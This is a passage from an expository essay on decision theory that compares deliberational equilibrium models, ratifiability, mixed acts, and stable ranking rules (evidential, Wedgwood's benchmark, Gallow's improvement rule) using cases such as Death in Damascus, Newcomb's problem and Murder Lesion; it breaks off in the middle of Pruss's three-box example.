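In the lopsided version of Death in Damascus, Aleppo is worth 9 − 5a and Damascus 1 + 5a, where a is the traveller's probability of going to Aleppo. If he begins evenly divided, the values are 6.5 and 3.5 and their average is 5, so his new probability for Aleppo is 0.5 × 6.5 / 5 = 0.65. Repeating the calculation gives:

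| Round | Probability of Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 6.50 | 3.50 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 5.75 | 4.25 | 5.23 |
| 2 | 0.715 | 5.42 | 4.58 | 5.18 |
| 3 | 0.749 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5.13 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Near the limit, each round removes about a third of the remaining distance. If he starts above 0.80, his probability falls towards that limit instead.

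This rule works only when all the values are positive, and it has a blind spot. A traveller who is certain of going to Damascus stays certain, because zero multiplied by anything is zero, even though Aleppo is then worth 9 to him and Damascus 1. Another of Skyrms's rules avoids this. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives it in a form equivalent to

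new p(A) = (k × p(A) + excess of A) / (k + sum of all the excesses)

The excess of an act is the amount by which its value exceeds the average, or zero if it doesn't. A larger k means more cautious adjustment. With k = 10, the traveller who was certain he would go to Damascus moves to a 44% probability of going to Aleppo. With k = 1, he jumps to 89%, which is past the equilibrium, and then falls back to 50%.

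This kind of overshooting causes the wavering in the original story. Armendt points out that a deliberator in Death in Damascus always converges if their probabilities change continuously, but may swing back and forth if they change in steps that don't shrink. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) presents the continuous form, in which an act's probability grows at a rate proportional to its lead over the alternative.

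Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, likes Skyrms's model but questions why finding that Aleppo is better should make the traveller more confident that he will go there. One answer is that the traveller knows he tends to do what he thinks best. In Joyce's version of the model, as Khan describes it, learning that an act has the higher expected value is evidence that the agent will choose it. This explains why the traveller's confidence rises, but not by how much. In Death in Damascus the amount makes little difference, because all reasonably cautious rules for adjusting his confidence bring it to the same final level.

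### Does she have to wait?

Joyce thinks a rational agent must keep deliberating until the process settles, as long as deliberating has no disadvantage, because stopping earlier would mean ignoring available information. He compares her to a blackjack player deciding whether to take another card. The player could estimate the odds from her own hand alone, but if other cards are face up on the table, she would be foolish to decide before looking at them. Similarly, an agent who finds that one act ranks first gains some evidence about what she will do, and therefore about the states. She can recalculate using this evidence, and she stops gaining more only at an equilibrium.

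In Murder Lesion, Mary's two acts tie when her probability of having the lesion is 1/4. Joyce concludes that Mary should end her deliberation with this probability and may then choose either act.

If P stays fixed, Mary's probability of shooting at that point is 9/28 (about 32%), as derived above, since 2/3 × 9/28 + 1/19 × 19/28 = 1/4. If she instead held fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, it would be 27.5%. If she thinks she is typical, she starts at 24%, so deliberation makes her somewhat more inclined to shoot. Joyce's view therefore does not imply that she must refrain, which is the verdict Egan wanted.

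The comparison with blackjack is imperfect, because the player can't tell beforehand whether the face-up cards will make her more or less willing to take another, whereas the traveller who begins evenly divided can work out that he will end up 80% confident of going to Aleppo. Given his initial beliefs, waiting even looks like a mistake. Going to Aleppo now is worth 6.5 to him, while an 80% chance of going there and a 20% chance of going to Damascus is worth only 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 5.9. Joyce could reply that, in holding those beliefs, he has ignored evidence available to him. But if he can already tell what that evidence will lead him to believe, it is hard to see why he should have begun at 50%.

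Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that an ideally rational person would not have the wrong act probabilities at any stage, so she is always in equilibrium. He treats the step-by-step model only as an aid to showing that an equilibrium exists. The underlying maxim, which he names after the singer Edith Piaf, is that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. A traveller who sets out for Aleppo because it currently leads by 6.5 to 3.5 violates this maxim, since he can foresee that he will soon wish he were going to Damascus.

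Armendt does not require an equilibrium. He judges acts by the beliefs the agent has when her deliberation ends, whenever that is. If the traveller has to leave after one round, with a 65% probability of choosing Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 5.75 and Damascus 4.25, so he should go to Aleppo. Armendt is not troubled that the traveller will regret this, because in this problem the traveller would regret going to either city. Armendt also plays down his disagreement with Joyce and Arntzenius, since an alert agent with unlimited time would reach the equilibrium anyway.

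But the traveller who reaches the equilibrium must still choose a city. Both are then worth 5, so he must break a tie, and knowing how he will break it can make the values unequal again. If he knows that he will choose Aleppo, he is certain of going there, and Damascus is worth 6 while Aleppo is worth 4. If he knows that he will toss a fair coin, his probability for Aleppo is 50%, and Aleppo is worth 6.5 while Damascus is worth 3.5.

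Skyrms uses a perfect predictor called the Mean Demon to make a similar point. The agent loses 50 if she does act 1 and the demon predicted it, 100 if she does act 2 and he predicted that, and nothing otherwise. Suppose she knows that she will do whichever act has the higher expected value. If she also knows how she would break a tie, no set of act probabilities is consistent with what she knows. If she doesn't know how she would break a tie, exactly one set is consistent, with 2/3 for act 1 and 1/3 for act 2.

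So the equilibrium lasts only while the agent does not know which option she will choose. Once the traveller picks Aleppo and knows it, he again ranks Damascus first. If he can still turn round, Gallow's complaint about permissions that lapse when someone uses them also applies at the end of deliberation.

### The starting point can decide the outcome

In the lopsided Death in Damascus, the traveller reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point except certainty. In the companion case, where a fairy godmother has left a cake in the city she predicted, the result depends on the starting point. If a is the traveller's probability of going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 1 + 5a and Damascus 9 − 5a. A traveller who begins 90% confident of Aleppo moves to 92%, then 93%, and eventually becomes certain of going there. One who begins at 50% moves to 35%, 17% and 4%, and becomes certain of going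 to Damascus. Only a traveller who begins at exactly 80% stays undecided.

The two travellers have the same V and P, and each has deliberated until his ranking settled, yet one ranks Aleppo first and the other Damascus. Gallow therefore does not count Skyrms's or Joyce's theory as stable. Both theories require the agent's initial act probabilities as an input. They remove the dependence on her forecast in many self-frustrating decisions, but not in self-reinforcing ones.

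Schwarz points out that an agent who starts with no leaning either way may not end up with the better outcome. Suppose a perfect predictor has predicted which of two acts she will do. The first is worth 3 whatever he predicted. The second is worth 4 if he predicted it and 0 if he didn't. When she is evenly divided, the second act has an expected value of only 2, so she moves towards the first and ends up with 3. If she had begun more than 75% confident that she would do the second, she would have ended up with 4.

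Gallow's sample rule permits any act that has a positive probability in some equilibrium, so its verdicts don't depend on where deliberation starts. Ranking all the rational acts as tied, above the others, gives a total preorder. In Newcomb's problem the only equilibrium is certainty of taking the thousand, so only taking it is rational. In the lopsided Death in Damascus the only equilibrium gives Aleppo a probability of 80%, so the rule permits both cities. The embryo case has three equilibria: certainty of the left embryo, certainty of the right one, and an even division. The rule again permits both acts, whatever the agent expects to do.

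The rule achieves stability by being very permissive. In the cake case it allows the traveller to choose Aleppo, where he is less likely to find the cake. An example of Skyrms's that Harper discusses is harder to accept. A very good predictor has put money under three shells according to which one he expects the agent to take:

| V, in dollars | He predicted shell 1 | He predicted shell 2 | He predicted shell 3 |
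|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Take shell 2 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Take shell 3 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

If she is certain of taking shell 1, it is worth ten cents and the others are worth nothing, so this is an equilibrium and the sample rule permits shell 1. Yet she can expect at least $10 if she takes shell 2 or shell 3. In a second equilibrium, shell 2 has a probability of 2/3 and shell 3 has a probability of 1/3, and each is worth about $73. Skyrms's deliberator reaches this equilibrium unless she starts out almost certain of shell 1. If she can't randomize, requiring her to choose a ratifiable act does worse than either approach, because shell 1 is the only ratifiable option.

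Arntzenius's theory handles this better. He thinks some equilibria are better than others, and he counts an act as rational only if one of the best equilibria gives it a positive probability. Gallow classifies this theory as stable, since V and P determine both what the equilibria are and how good they are. The theory rules out the ten-cent shell wherever the agent began. Gallow offers the sample rule only to illustrate the definition of stability, so its permissiveness doesn't count against stable rules in general.

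### Choosing by chance

Khan distinguishes two ways to understand an equilibrium that divides its probability among several acts. Skyrms treats it as a state of indecision, in which the agent still has only the ordinary acts to choose from. On Joyce's view, an agent with a suitable chance device may also perform a mixed act by letting the device choose for her with the equilibrium probabilities.

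Harper defends mixed acts and argues that an agent may not need a chance device to perform one. Suppose a man in the original Death in Damascus has reasoned himself into an even division between the two cities. Whenever he leans towards one, he reasons his way back to the even division. He is then in effect a chance device himself, equally likely to go to either city if something forces him to choose. Harper notes that game theorists have long accepted such solutions in games where each player tries to outguess the other. If dying is worth −100 and living 0, the even mixture guarantees an expected value of −50 whatever Death does.

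Harper applies the same reasoning to a problem that Reed Richter had used against causal decision theory. The agent and a partner each choose between two acts, and she expects him to choose as she does. They get 10 each if both choose the first act, 100 each if they choose differently, and −1,000 each if both choose the second. Richter thought it was obvious that she should choose the first. Harper replies that she should mix, choosing the first with probability of about 92.4%. If her partner adopts the same mixture, her expected payoff is 16.8.

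Both answers depend on an assumption about the result of mixing. Harper explicitly assumes that Death can foresee which mixture the man adopts but not which option it selects. Richter's case similarly requires the partner's device to operate independently of hers. If the two devices always gave the same result, mixing would be worth 0.924 × 10 − 0.076 × 1,000, or about −66.

The assumption matters just as much to the lopsided Death in Damascus. If Death can foresee only that the traveller has an 80% chance of going to Aleppo, the traveller has a 50% chance of living. But if Death foresees the traveller's destination as well as he foresees a direct decision, the traveller lives 40% of the time when the device sends him to Aleppo and 10% of the time when it sends him to Damascus. His overall chance of living is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. Skyrms's average puts the value of being undecided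 at 5, but on this assumption it is 3.4.

In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected value in many of the cases it is supposed to solve, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. Joyce himself sees practical difficulties with mixed acts, since someone might penalize the agent for randomizing, or she might go back on the result. The traveller has a strong reason to do the latter. If his device selects Damascus and he accepts this, he becomes 90% confident that Death is there, so going to Aleppo is worth 9 to him and going to Damascus is worth 1. Skyrms also warned that a demon might foresee the randomization or its outcome, and that we can't assume that a ratifiable act exists.

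### Equilibria in which nobody can rest

In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz develops a further problem created by the gap between 5 and 3.4. He imagines that Death always foresees how a state of indecision will resolve. A man who is evenly divided between Damascus and Aleppo is then certain to die. But he doesn't know which city Death is in, so he thinks a straight decision to go to either would give him a 50% chance of living. Both straight decisions look better than staying undecided, but if he makes one, the other city looks better, so he can't settle in any state.

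Suppose also that Death is right only 60% of the time about straight decisions. Then a man who simply decides has a 40% chance of living, while an undecided man has none. Schwarz is tempted to say that the man should decide, and that it doesn't matter on which city, but this would recommend an act that isn't ratifiable. He is not sure whether to call the case a dilemma in which every option is irrational, say that the norms give no answer or an indeterminate one, or find a backup rule. Harper is content for causal decision theory to make no recommendation when no act, pure or mixed, is ratifiable.

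In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow objects that these cases do have equilibria in the usual sense. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one set of equilibrium act probabilities in any decision with finitely many acts. If we add staying undecided as a third option that always leads to death, the equilibrium gives it zero probability and each city a probability of one half. But giving the two cities equal probability seems to be just what being undecided between them is. The theory would then both require indecision and forbid it. Gallow infers that someone who holds this theory should not treat indecision as an option. Schwarz accepts this, but maintains that a theory that recommends indecision must still take account of the bad consequences of being undecided.

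Gallow's point defends the sample rule, which needs only equilibria that someone can calculate from V and P. It is a weaker defense of Joyce's view, because Joyce wants the agent to reach the equilibrium herself before she acts. Telling the agent to deliberate until she is appropriately unsure is bad advice if an onlooker will strike her down for being unsure.

In Schwarz's other example, the agent can settle on one option, but it is terrible. She can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has foreseen where she will end up, even if she gets there through indecision. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet her there for an ordeal worth −1, which she would escape by going to the other of the two. Going to Homs would mean torture, worth −10. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that makes Aleppo and Damascus worth −25 and Homs −20. If she decides on Homs, she will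 be glad that she isn't in either of the other cities. If she decides on Aleppo or Damascus, she will wish that she had chosen the other. If she is evenly divided between those two, she is sure to suffer the −1, and deciding on either looks better, at −0.5.

Homs is therefore the only one of the three cities that she can choose without wanting to change her mind, but it looks crazy to accept −20 to avoid an unratifiable choice worth −1. Schwarz notes that a causalist could defend Homs the way causalists defend taking the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem, by pointing out that the gas is already in place. He also takes seriously the alternative view that an agent may choose an unratifiable act when every ratifiable act is much worse.

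### More than two options

Even an equilibrium that carries no penalty may be out of reach. With three or more acts, as Armendt notes, deliberation may have no equilibrium to settle into under a given update rule. The following decision, modelled on the game of rock, paper, scissors, shows how this can happen. A perfect predictor has arranged the values so that, whichever act the agent chooses, another would have been better:

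| V | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The only equilibrium gives each act a probability of 1/3. Suppose she starts close to it, with 40% for A and 30% each for B and C, and uses the multiplying rule. B soon takes the lead and peaks at about 45%. Then C peaks at about 55%, and A at about 72%. The swings keep growing, so she moves further from the equilibrium the longer she deliberates. The average value here is always 1, so each round multiplies each act's probability by its expected value. The three expected values are positive and always add up to 3, so their product is at most 1. The product of her probabilities therefore shrinks every round, but it would have to grow for her to approach 1/3 each.

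If her probabilities change continuously instead, they circle the equilibrium forever without getting closer. But if a correctly predicted act is worth 0.99 instead of 1, they spiral inwards and eventually settle, and if it is worth 1.01, they spiral outwards. *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* uses this kind of sensitivity to answer Hare and Hedden's argument against causal decision theory. The sensitivity is awkward for anyone who thinks rationality requires waiting for deliberation to settle, because whether it ever settles may depend on differences in value too small for the agent to notice.

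Skyrms allows that a short-sighted deliberator may never converge. He suggests that an agent who can see that no act is ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act with the highest current expected value, despite the regret she foresees. This is close to Armendt's view, and it means accepting that the advice will not always settle before she acts.

Deliberation also takes time. Armendt points out that it uses up opportunities even when nothing else is at stake, and that no sensible theory tells people to keep deliberating no matter what they lose by it. An agent should go on only while the expected benefit of further thought is at least as great as that of acting now. Joyce would agree, since his requirement covers only free information. Armendt recommends that people who can see their deliberation heading towards a tie just pick one of the tied options. This saves them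 from calculating exact equilibrium probabilities, but they still have to know which options are tied. For example, in Skyrms's shell game, someone who picks at random from all three shells has a one-in-three chance of taking the one that never holds more than ten cents.

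## Which rules rank two options without asking what you expect to do?

An agent who follows a stable rule doesn't have to wait for her deliberation to settle, because her ranking doesn't change when her leanings do. With only two acts, several stable rules use only the four entries in the table of conditional expected values. In the lopsided Death in Damascus, a traveller who goes to Aleppo can expect 4 there and would have expected 6 in Damascus. One who goes to Damascus can expect 1 there and would have expected 9 in Aleppo. The rules differ in which of these numbers they compare.

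### Evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory compares only EV(A given A) with EV(B given B), so it ranks Aleppo first, by 4 to 1. The values of each option given the other, 6 and 9, don't affect the ranking.

The main objection to evidential decision theory is that it gives an option credit for good news about things the agent can't affect. Pruss mentions the standard example in *More decision theory stuff* (2025), where an undetected cancer makes people more likely to smoke but smoking does not cause the cancer. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to someone and the cancer −100, and his probability of having it is 20% if he smokes and 10% if he refrains. Smoking then scores −19 and refraining −10, so evidential decision theory ranks refraining higher. Yet he would be better off by 1 if he smoked, whether or not he has the cancer.

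Ellery Eells and others defend the theory by arguing that if the cancer leads people to smoke by producing a craving, the agent can feel that craving (the "tickle" that gives this defence its name) before he chooses. Once he has taken it into account, he learns nothing more about the cancer from smoking. The two columns of P are then the same, and evidential decision theory ranks smoking higher. The ranking has changed only because P has, so the theory is still stable.

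Gallow accepts that a tickle can work like this but doubts that it always will. People can't always tell what they want or how strongly. Even someone who can tell may not know exactly how his desires will lead to a choice. And a person who chooses without reflecting may never notice a tickle, although the theory must still classify his choice as rational or irrational.

### Wedgwood's benchmark theory

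Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, keeps the conditional probabilities but uses them to weight a different quantity. He sets a benchmark b(K) for each state K and counts only how far an act's value lies above or below it:

Score(A) = Σ over K of P(K given A) × [V(A, K) − b(K)]

For a choice between two acts, he puts the benchmark halfway between their values in that state. In Death in Damascus, one city is worth 10 and the other 0 wherever Death is, so the benchmark is always 5. Surviving counts as +5 and dying as −5:

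- Aleppo: 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 5 = −1
- Damascus: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4

Aleppo ranks first again. In Newcomb's problem, taking the thousand dollars is worth 1,000 more than refusing it, whether or not the million is in the other box. Taking it is always 500 above the benchmark and refusing it 500 below, so taking it ranks first however reliable the predictor is.

Wedgwood's case for benchmarks begins with Gandalf in *The Lord of the Rings*, who tells Frodo that our only decision is what to do with the time we have been given. Wedgwood reads "the time" as the state that actually obtains. An agent can't bring about a nicer state, so to find the objectively best act, she needs to know only how her acts compare in the actual one. If she is unsure which state that is, she should consider how much better one act is than the other in each. Causal decision theory already works this way, because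 adding the same amount to both acts in a state never changes its ranking, though it can change evidential decision theory's.

Wedgwood defends the conditional probabilities by comparing choice with belief. Someone may have excellent evidence that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it is. But the combined claim would be false if he believed it, because he would then believe that it was raining. Wedgwood concludes that a person should assess a claim by how likely it would be to be true if he believed it and, similarly, an act by how good it is likely to be if he chooses it.

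A causalist can resist this comparison. Believing the claim about the rain makes it false, whereas going to Aleppo does not bring Death there. The traveller's choice only gives him evidence about where Death already was. Wedgwood needs the further premise that such foreseeable evidence should also affect the traveller's choice. Gallow argues for this premise when he criticises causal decision theory for ignoring what the agent can learn by choosing.

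### Gallow's improvement rule

Gallow reaches nearly the same place by reformulating causal decision theory. Say that the expected improvement of A over B is EV(A) − EV(B). The expected improvement of B over A is the same number with its sign reversed, so ranking two acts by expected improvement is the same as ranking them by expected value. Gallow's change is to calculate each improvement on the supposition that the agent chooses the act in question. A then ranks above B when

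EV(A given A) − EV(B given A) > EV(B given B) − EV(A given B)

In Death in Damascus, the left side is 4 − 6 = −2 for Aleppo and the right side is 1 − 9 = −8 for Damascus. Whichever city he chooses, the traveller gets the bad news that the other would probably have been better, but the news is less bad if he chooses Aleppo. In the companion case with the cake, both choices bring good news, and Damascus ranks first because it scores 8 and Aleppo scores 2.

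Gallow thinks that evidential decision theory is right to consider the news an act brings, but that it considers the wrong kind of news. An act can be evidence both about how much the world has already provided and about how much the agent will add by choosing it. She controls only what she adds, so he thinks only news about that should guide her.

When there are only two acts, this rule and the midpoint version of Wedgwood's always agree. Each act's value is half as far from the midpoint of the two values as it is from the other act's value, so each benchmark score is half the corresponding improvement score.

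### Barnett's graded ratifiability

David James Barnett proposed the same ranking for two acts under the name "graded ratifiability". Pruss worked out the formula independently and then found that Barnett already had it. According to Pruss, Barnett calls EV(A given A) − EV(B given A) A's degree of ratifiability. An act is ratifiable when this number is zero or more. Ratifiability alone can't separate the cities in either case, because neither is ratifiable in Death in Damascus and both are in the cake case. Aleppo has the higher degree in Death in Damascus, and Damascus has the higher degree in the cake case.

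Gallow and Barnett disagree only when there are three or more acts. According to Gallow, Barnett holds that an agent should prefer A to B whenever she would prefer A if they were the only two options, even if her preferences then form a cycle. Gallow gives up the weaker preferences to avoid cycles.

Pruss's example shows why someone might want such a rule. A nearly perfect predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he thought the agent would choose. The agent has evidence that she is 75% likely to choose box A, and choosing A costs $10. Under causal decision theory, A is worth about $65 and B about $25, so she should pay the $10. That looks pointless, since she is nearly certain to find $100 in whichever box she takes. The improvement rule favors B, which scores about 110, compared with about 90 for A. (Pruss puts B's score at about 100, which leaves out the fee she would have paid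 for an empty box A.) Even so, Pruss calls the rule gerrymandered and says he doesn't know how to extend it beyond two options.

A little algebra makes it look less artificial. Moving the subtracted terms across the inequality gives

EV(A given A) + EV(A given B) > EV(B given B) + EV(B given A)

Dividing both sides by two gives the causal expected values of A (left) and B (right) for an agent who thinks she is equally likely to choose either act. So when there are two acts, the improvement rule ranks them as causal decision theory would for that agent, whatever the actual agent expects to do. In Death in Damascus, those values are 6.5 for Aleppo and 3.5 for Damascus.

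This also connects the rule to the model of deliberation. In a self-reinforcing decision, the rule ranks first the act that an evenly divided deliberator would drift towards. In a self-frustrating decision, it ranks first the act with the higher probability at equilibrium, such as Aleppo at 80%.

A causalist may ask why someone with good evidence about what she will do should follow advice suited to someone with none. A defender of equal weights can reply that they come from applying the same test to each act, supposing she chooses it, and don't represent anyone's opinion about what she will do. Any other weights would favour one of the acts before she had looked at its values.

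### How the verdicts compare

Two more decisions help to distinguish the rules. In the first, the traveller's family lives in Aleppo. Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, assigns a value of 100 to dying in Aleppo and 1,100 to surviving there, and a value of 0 to dying in Damascus and 1,000 to surviving there. Death's predictions are practically certain to be right.

The second case comes from Wedgwood. A predictor offers an agent two boxes, Left and Right, and she must take one. She is certain that the predictor has correctly predicted her choice. If the predictor expected her to take Left, Left contains $100 and Right contains $120. If the predictor expected her to take Right, Left contains $1,000 and Right contains $500.

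Each cell below gives the two acts' scores, in the order the acts appear in the first column, followed by the act that ranks first. Barnett's rule gives the same scores as the improvement rule. The equilibrium rule assigns no scores and permits any act that has positive probability in some equilibrium.

| Decision | Evidential | Midpoint benchmark | Improvement | Equilibrium rule permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
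| Newcomb: take, refuse | 201,000, 800,000: refuse | 500, −500: take | 1,000, −1,000: take | Take |
| Lopsided Death: Aleppo, Damascus | 4, 1: Aleppo | −1, −4: Aleppo | −2, −8: Aleppo | Both |
| Lopsided cake: Aleppo, Damascus | 6, 9: Damascus | 1, 4: Damascus | 2, 8: Damascus | Both |
| Murder Lesion: shoot, refrain | −16.7, 0: refrain | −8.3, −3.9: refrain | −16.7, −7.9: refrain | Both |
| Family in Aleppo: Aleppo, Damascus | 100, 0: Aleppo | −450, −550: Aleppo | −900, −1,100: Aleppo | Both |
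| Wedgwood's boxes: Left, Right | 100, 500: Right | −10, −250: Left | −20, −500: Left | Both |

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends leaving the thousand dollars and the other rules recommend taking it, but all of them use only V and P. Stability therefore doesn't settle whether to take the money, and an evidentialist can't claim that hers is the only theory whose advice stays the same.

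The rules differ in whether they count the million dollars. Suppose we subtract $1,000,000 from the payoffs of both acts in the state where the predictor expected a refusal. Taking is then worth $1,000 in both states and refusing is worth $0, so evidential decision theory ranks taking first. The benchmark and improvement scores don't change. Anyone who thinks the million should affect the choice has a reason to prefer evidential decision theory, but that reason has nothing to do with the agent's forecast.

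The equilibrium rule ranks one act above the other only in Newcomb's problem. Podgorski thinks this is a serious weakness when the traveller's family is in Aleppo. The equilibrium gives Aleppo a probability of 55%, but intuitively it is the only reasonable place to go, because if he has to die, he would much rather die among people he loves. The other rules all agree.

### Where should the benchmark lie?

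Wedgwood admits that the benchmark need not be the midpoint of the two values. A benchmark at the better value would measure an act by its expected shortfall, which he calls regret. A benchmark at the worse value would measure it by its expected advantage, which he calls relief. He rejects both because each ignores something important.

If only regret counts, Amelia's envelopes tie. She is certain that whichever envelope she picks is the better one, so she regrets neither choice, even though one gives her $2 and the other $1. Counting only relief fails in Egan's case of Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Suppose that pressing is worth −90 if he is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and that refraining is worth 0. Suppose also that pressing would make him certain he is a psychopath, and refraining would make him certain he isn't. Whichever he does, he is sure that the other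 act would have been better, so both acts have a relief of zero. Relief doesn't reflect the difference between pressing, which is worse than refraining by 90 if he presses, and refraining, which is worse than pressing by only 10 if he refrains.

With less reliable evidence, moving the benchmark can reverse the ranking. In Joyce's figures for Murder Lesion, shooting has an expected advantage of 3.3 (a one-third chance of gaining 10) and an expected shortfall of 20 (a two-thirds chance of losing 30). For refraining, they are about 1.6 and 9.5. Mary should therefore shoot if only relief counts (3.3 against 1.6), but refrain if only regret counts (−9.5 against −20). The ranking switches when the benchmark is one seventh of the way from the worse value to the better one.

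The midpoint is arguably the right benchmark, because only it gives equal weight to an advantage and a shortfall of the same size. Gallow's derivation produces the same ranking without a benchmark, so a defender of the two-act rule doesn't have to choose one.

With a third act, the problem is harder to avoid. The natural extension sets the benchmark in each state at the average value of all the acts, so a terrible option can change the order of the others. In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, Schwarz adds an act X to Paul's decision that is worse than both of the others. X is worth −210 if Paul is a psychopath and −10 if he isn't, and choosing it would give him no evidence about which he is. Without X, pressing scores −45 and refraining −5. With X, the benchmarks fall to −100 and 0, so pressing scores 10 and refraining 0, and the rule now favors pressing.

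Wedgwood anticipates this problem, since people always have countless dreadful options, such as giving all their money to a politician they despise. He suggests leaving out of the average both acts that the agent is virtually certain she will never choose and dominated acts. A dominated act is never better than some alternative and is worse than it in at least one state.

The first exclusion makes the theory depend again on what the agent expects to do. If Paul goes from being certain that he won't choose X to thinking that he might, X counts in the average again and pressing ranks above refraining, even though V and P haven't changed. Gallow lists Wedgwood's theory among the stable ones, but with this exclusion it doesn't meet his definition of stability. Schwarz separately objects that we can simply stipulate that Paul isn't certain he will avoid X.

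Excluding dominated acts requires only V, so it does not threaten stability. But Schwarz points out that in Newcomb's problem it removes refusing the money before any comparison, leaving one option. He also reports Rachael Briggs's point that X would no longer be dominated if it were the best act in some further state of negligible probability, but X still shouldn't affect whether Paul presses. Wedgwood's version also excludes acts that tie with a better alternative in some states, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary game theory, where players can use such acts in equilibrium.

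Another of Schwarz's examples contains no dominated act. An agent may press a red button, a green button or neither, and she is confident that her twin will do the same. Her payoffs depend on what her twin does:

| V, in dollars | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Press green | 5 | 5 | −40 |
| Press neither | 0 | 10 | 0 |

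The averages for the three states are 5, 5 and −10. If she is certain that she and her twin will choose alike, red scores 5, green scores 0 and pressing neither scores 10. Under benchmark theory, she should therefore press neither button and receive nothing, when she could press red and receive $10. This happens because the −40 for pressing green lowers the average in the state where her twin presses neither. Gallow's method avoids this result by comparing acts directly. When red is compared with neither, red scores 10 and neither scores −10.

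### The smaller shortfall

Schwarz also has an objection that involves only two acts, so it applies to Gallow and Barnett as well. He raises the value of killing the psychopaths when Paul isn't one of them from 10 to 100. Pressing has an improvement score of −90, because Paul would be certain he had killed himself. Refraining scores −100, because he would be certain he had given up something worth 100. All three versions of the two-act rule therefore rank pressing above refraining.

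Schwarz does not find it obvious that pressing is wrong even in the original case. He argues that whatever makes it seem wrong, such as the thought that pressing is virtually guaranteed to kill Paul, still applies when the prize is larger. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses Egan's cases to support the improvement rule. The rule forbids pressing only while the prize is below 90, but the thought that pressing would kill Paul applies however large the prize is. Evidential decision theory fits that thought better, since it compares −90 with 0 whatever the prize.

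A defender can answer that the prize ought to matter. If Paul refrains, he has overwhelming evidence that he could have pressed the button safely and gained 100. The numbers already include how bad dying would be for him, so if the larger prize seems irrelevant to us, we may not be taking it as seriously as he does. This reply is consistent, but it requires us to correct our intuition in one version of the case while relying on it in the other.

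The same disagreement appears in Wedgwood's boxes. An agent expects $100 if she takes Left and $500 if she takes Right. Wedgwood thinks she should take Left, because taking Right would just give her good news about how much money is on the table. He reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed. He can't answer them by saying that Right is dominated, because Right contains $20 more than Left if the predictor expected Left. That reply is available only in cases like Newcomb's problem, where refusing the money is dominated.

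### Dominated acts

With only two acts, the improvement rule never ranks a dominated act first. If A is better than B in every state, A's score is positive and B's is negative, whatever the probabilities. The rule also never prefers an unratifiable act to a ratifiable one, because a ratifiable act scores at least zero and an unratifiable act scores less. When evidential decision theory refuses the thousand dollars, it ranks a dominated act first and prefers an unratifiable act to a ratifiable one.

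With more than two acts, Gallow accepts that an agent should sometimes choose a dominated act. His example is a version of the two buttons that Spencer and Wells describe, in which pressing with the right hand earns a $5 bonus but makes it much easier for the predictor to put the $100 on the other button. Pressing white with the right hand dominates pressing white with the left. When the agent compares these two acts, the right-hand press scores 5 and the left-hand press −5, a difference of 10. When she compares pressing white with her left hand and pressing black with her right, the scores are −5 and −75, a difference of 70. Gallow gives priority to the larger difference, so the left-hand presses rank highest.

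Gallow defends this with an analogy. God asks someone to name a whole number and promises that many days in heaven. Every number is dominated by a larger one, but it would be odd to conclude that the person can't rationally name any. Gallow thinks that an objection that applies to every option doesn't count against any of them.

The analogy is imperfect because the person in heaven has no undominated option, while the agent at the buttons has two, the right-hand presses. Gallow replies that the agent also has a strong reason against each of those. If she presses black with her right hand, she will be 90% confident that the $100 was on white. She therefore has a reason against each of her four acts, and Gallow thinks domination is the lesser fault here. Someone who thinks domination rules an option out will reject this weighing of reasons.

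Benchmark theory can recommend a dominated act for a much worse reason. Schwarz gives the agent and her twin a different set of payoffs:

| V, in dollars | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | 5 | 30 | 200 |
| Press green | 55 | 0 | 40 |
| Press neither | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The averages are 40, 30 and 100, so red scores −35, green −30 and neither −40. The theory ranks green first, although she expects to receive nothing from it and pressing neither is certain to pay more. Wedgwood's exclusion rule would remove green, but red then beats neither, with −27.5 against −70. She would give up a certain $60 for an expected $5. The improvement rule also ranks red above neither when these are the only two options, with −55 against −140, because red would have paid $200 if she had been going to press neither. Schwarz raised the same problem about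 Paul's larger prize.

### Unratifiable acts

Gallow's method can also rank an unratifiable act above the only ratifiable one. Commenting on Pruss's post, Schwarz recommends ignoring any prior evidence about one's choice and taking the best ratifiable act. This works well in simple self-reinforcing decisions, such as his earlier example of a choice between a sure 3 and an act worth 4 if a perfect predictor foresaw it and 0 otherwise. Both acts are ratifiable, and Schwarz's proposal selects the second. The improvement rule scores them 3 and 1 and selects the first, so an agent who follows it expects to get 3 rather than 4.

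Pruss replies with three boxes whose contents depend on a prediction:

| V, in dollars | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 100 | 150 | 0 |
| Take B | 140 | 90 | 0 |
| Take C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

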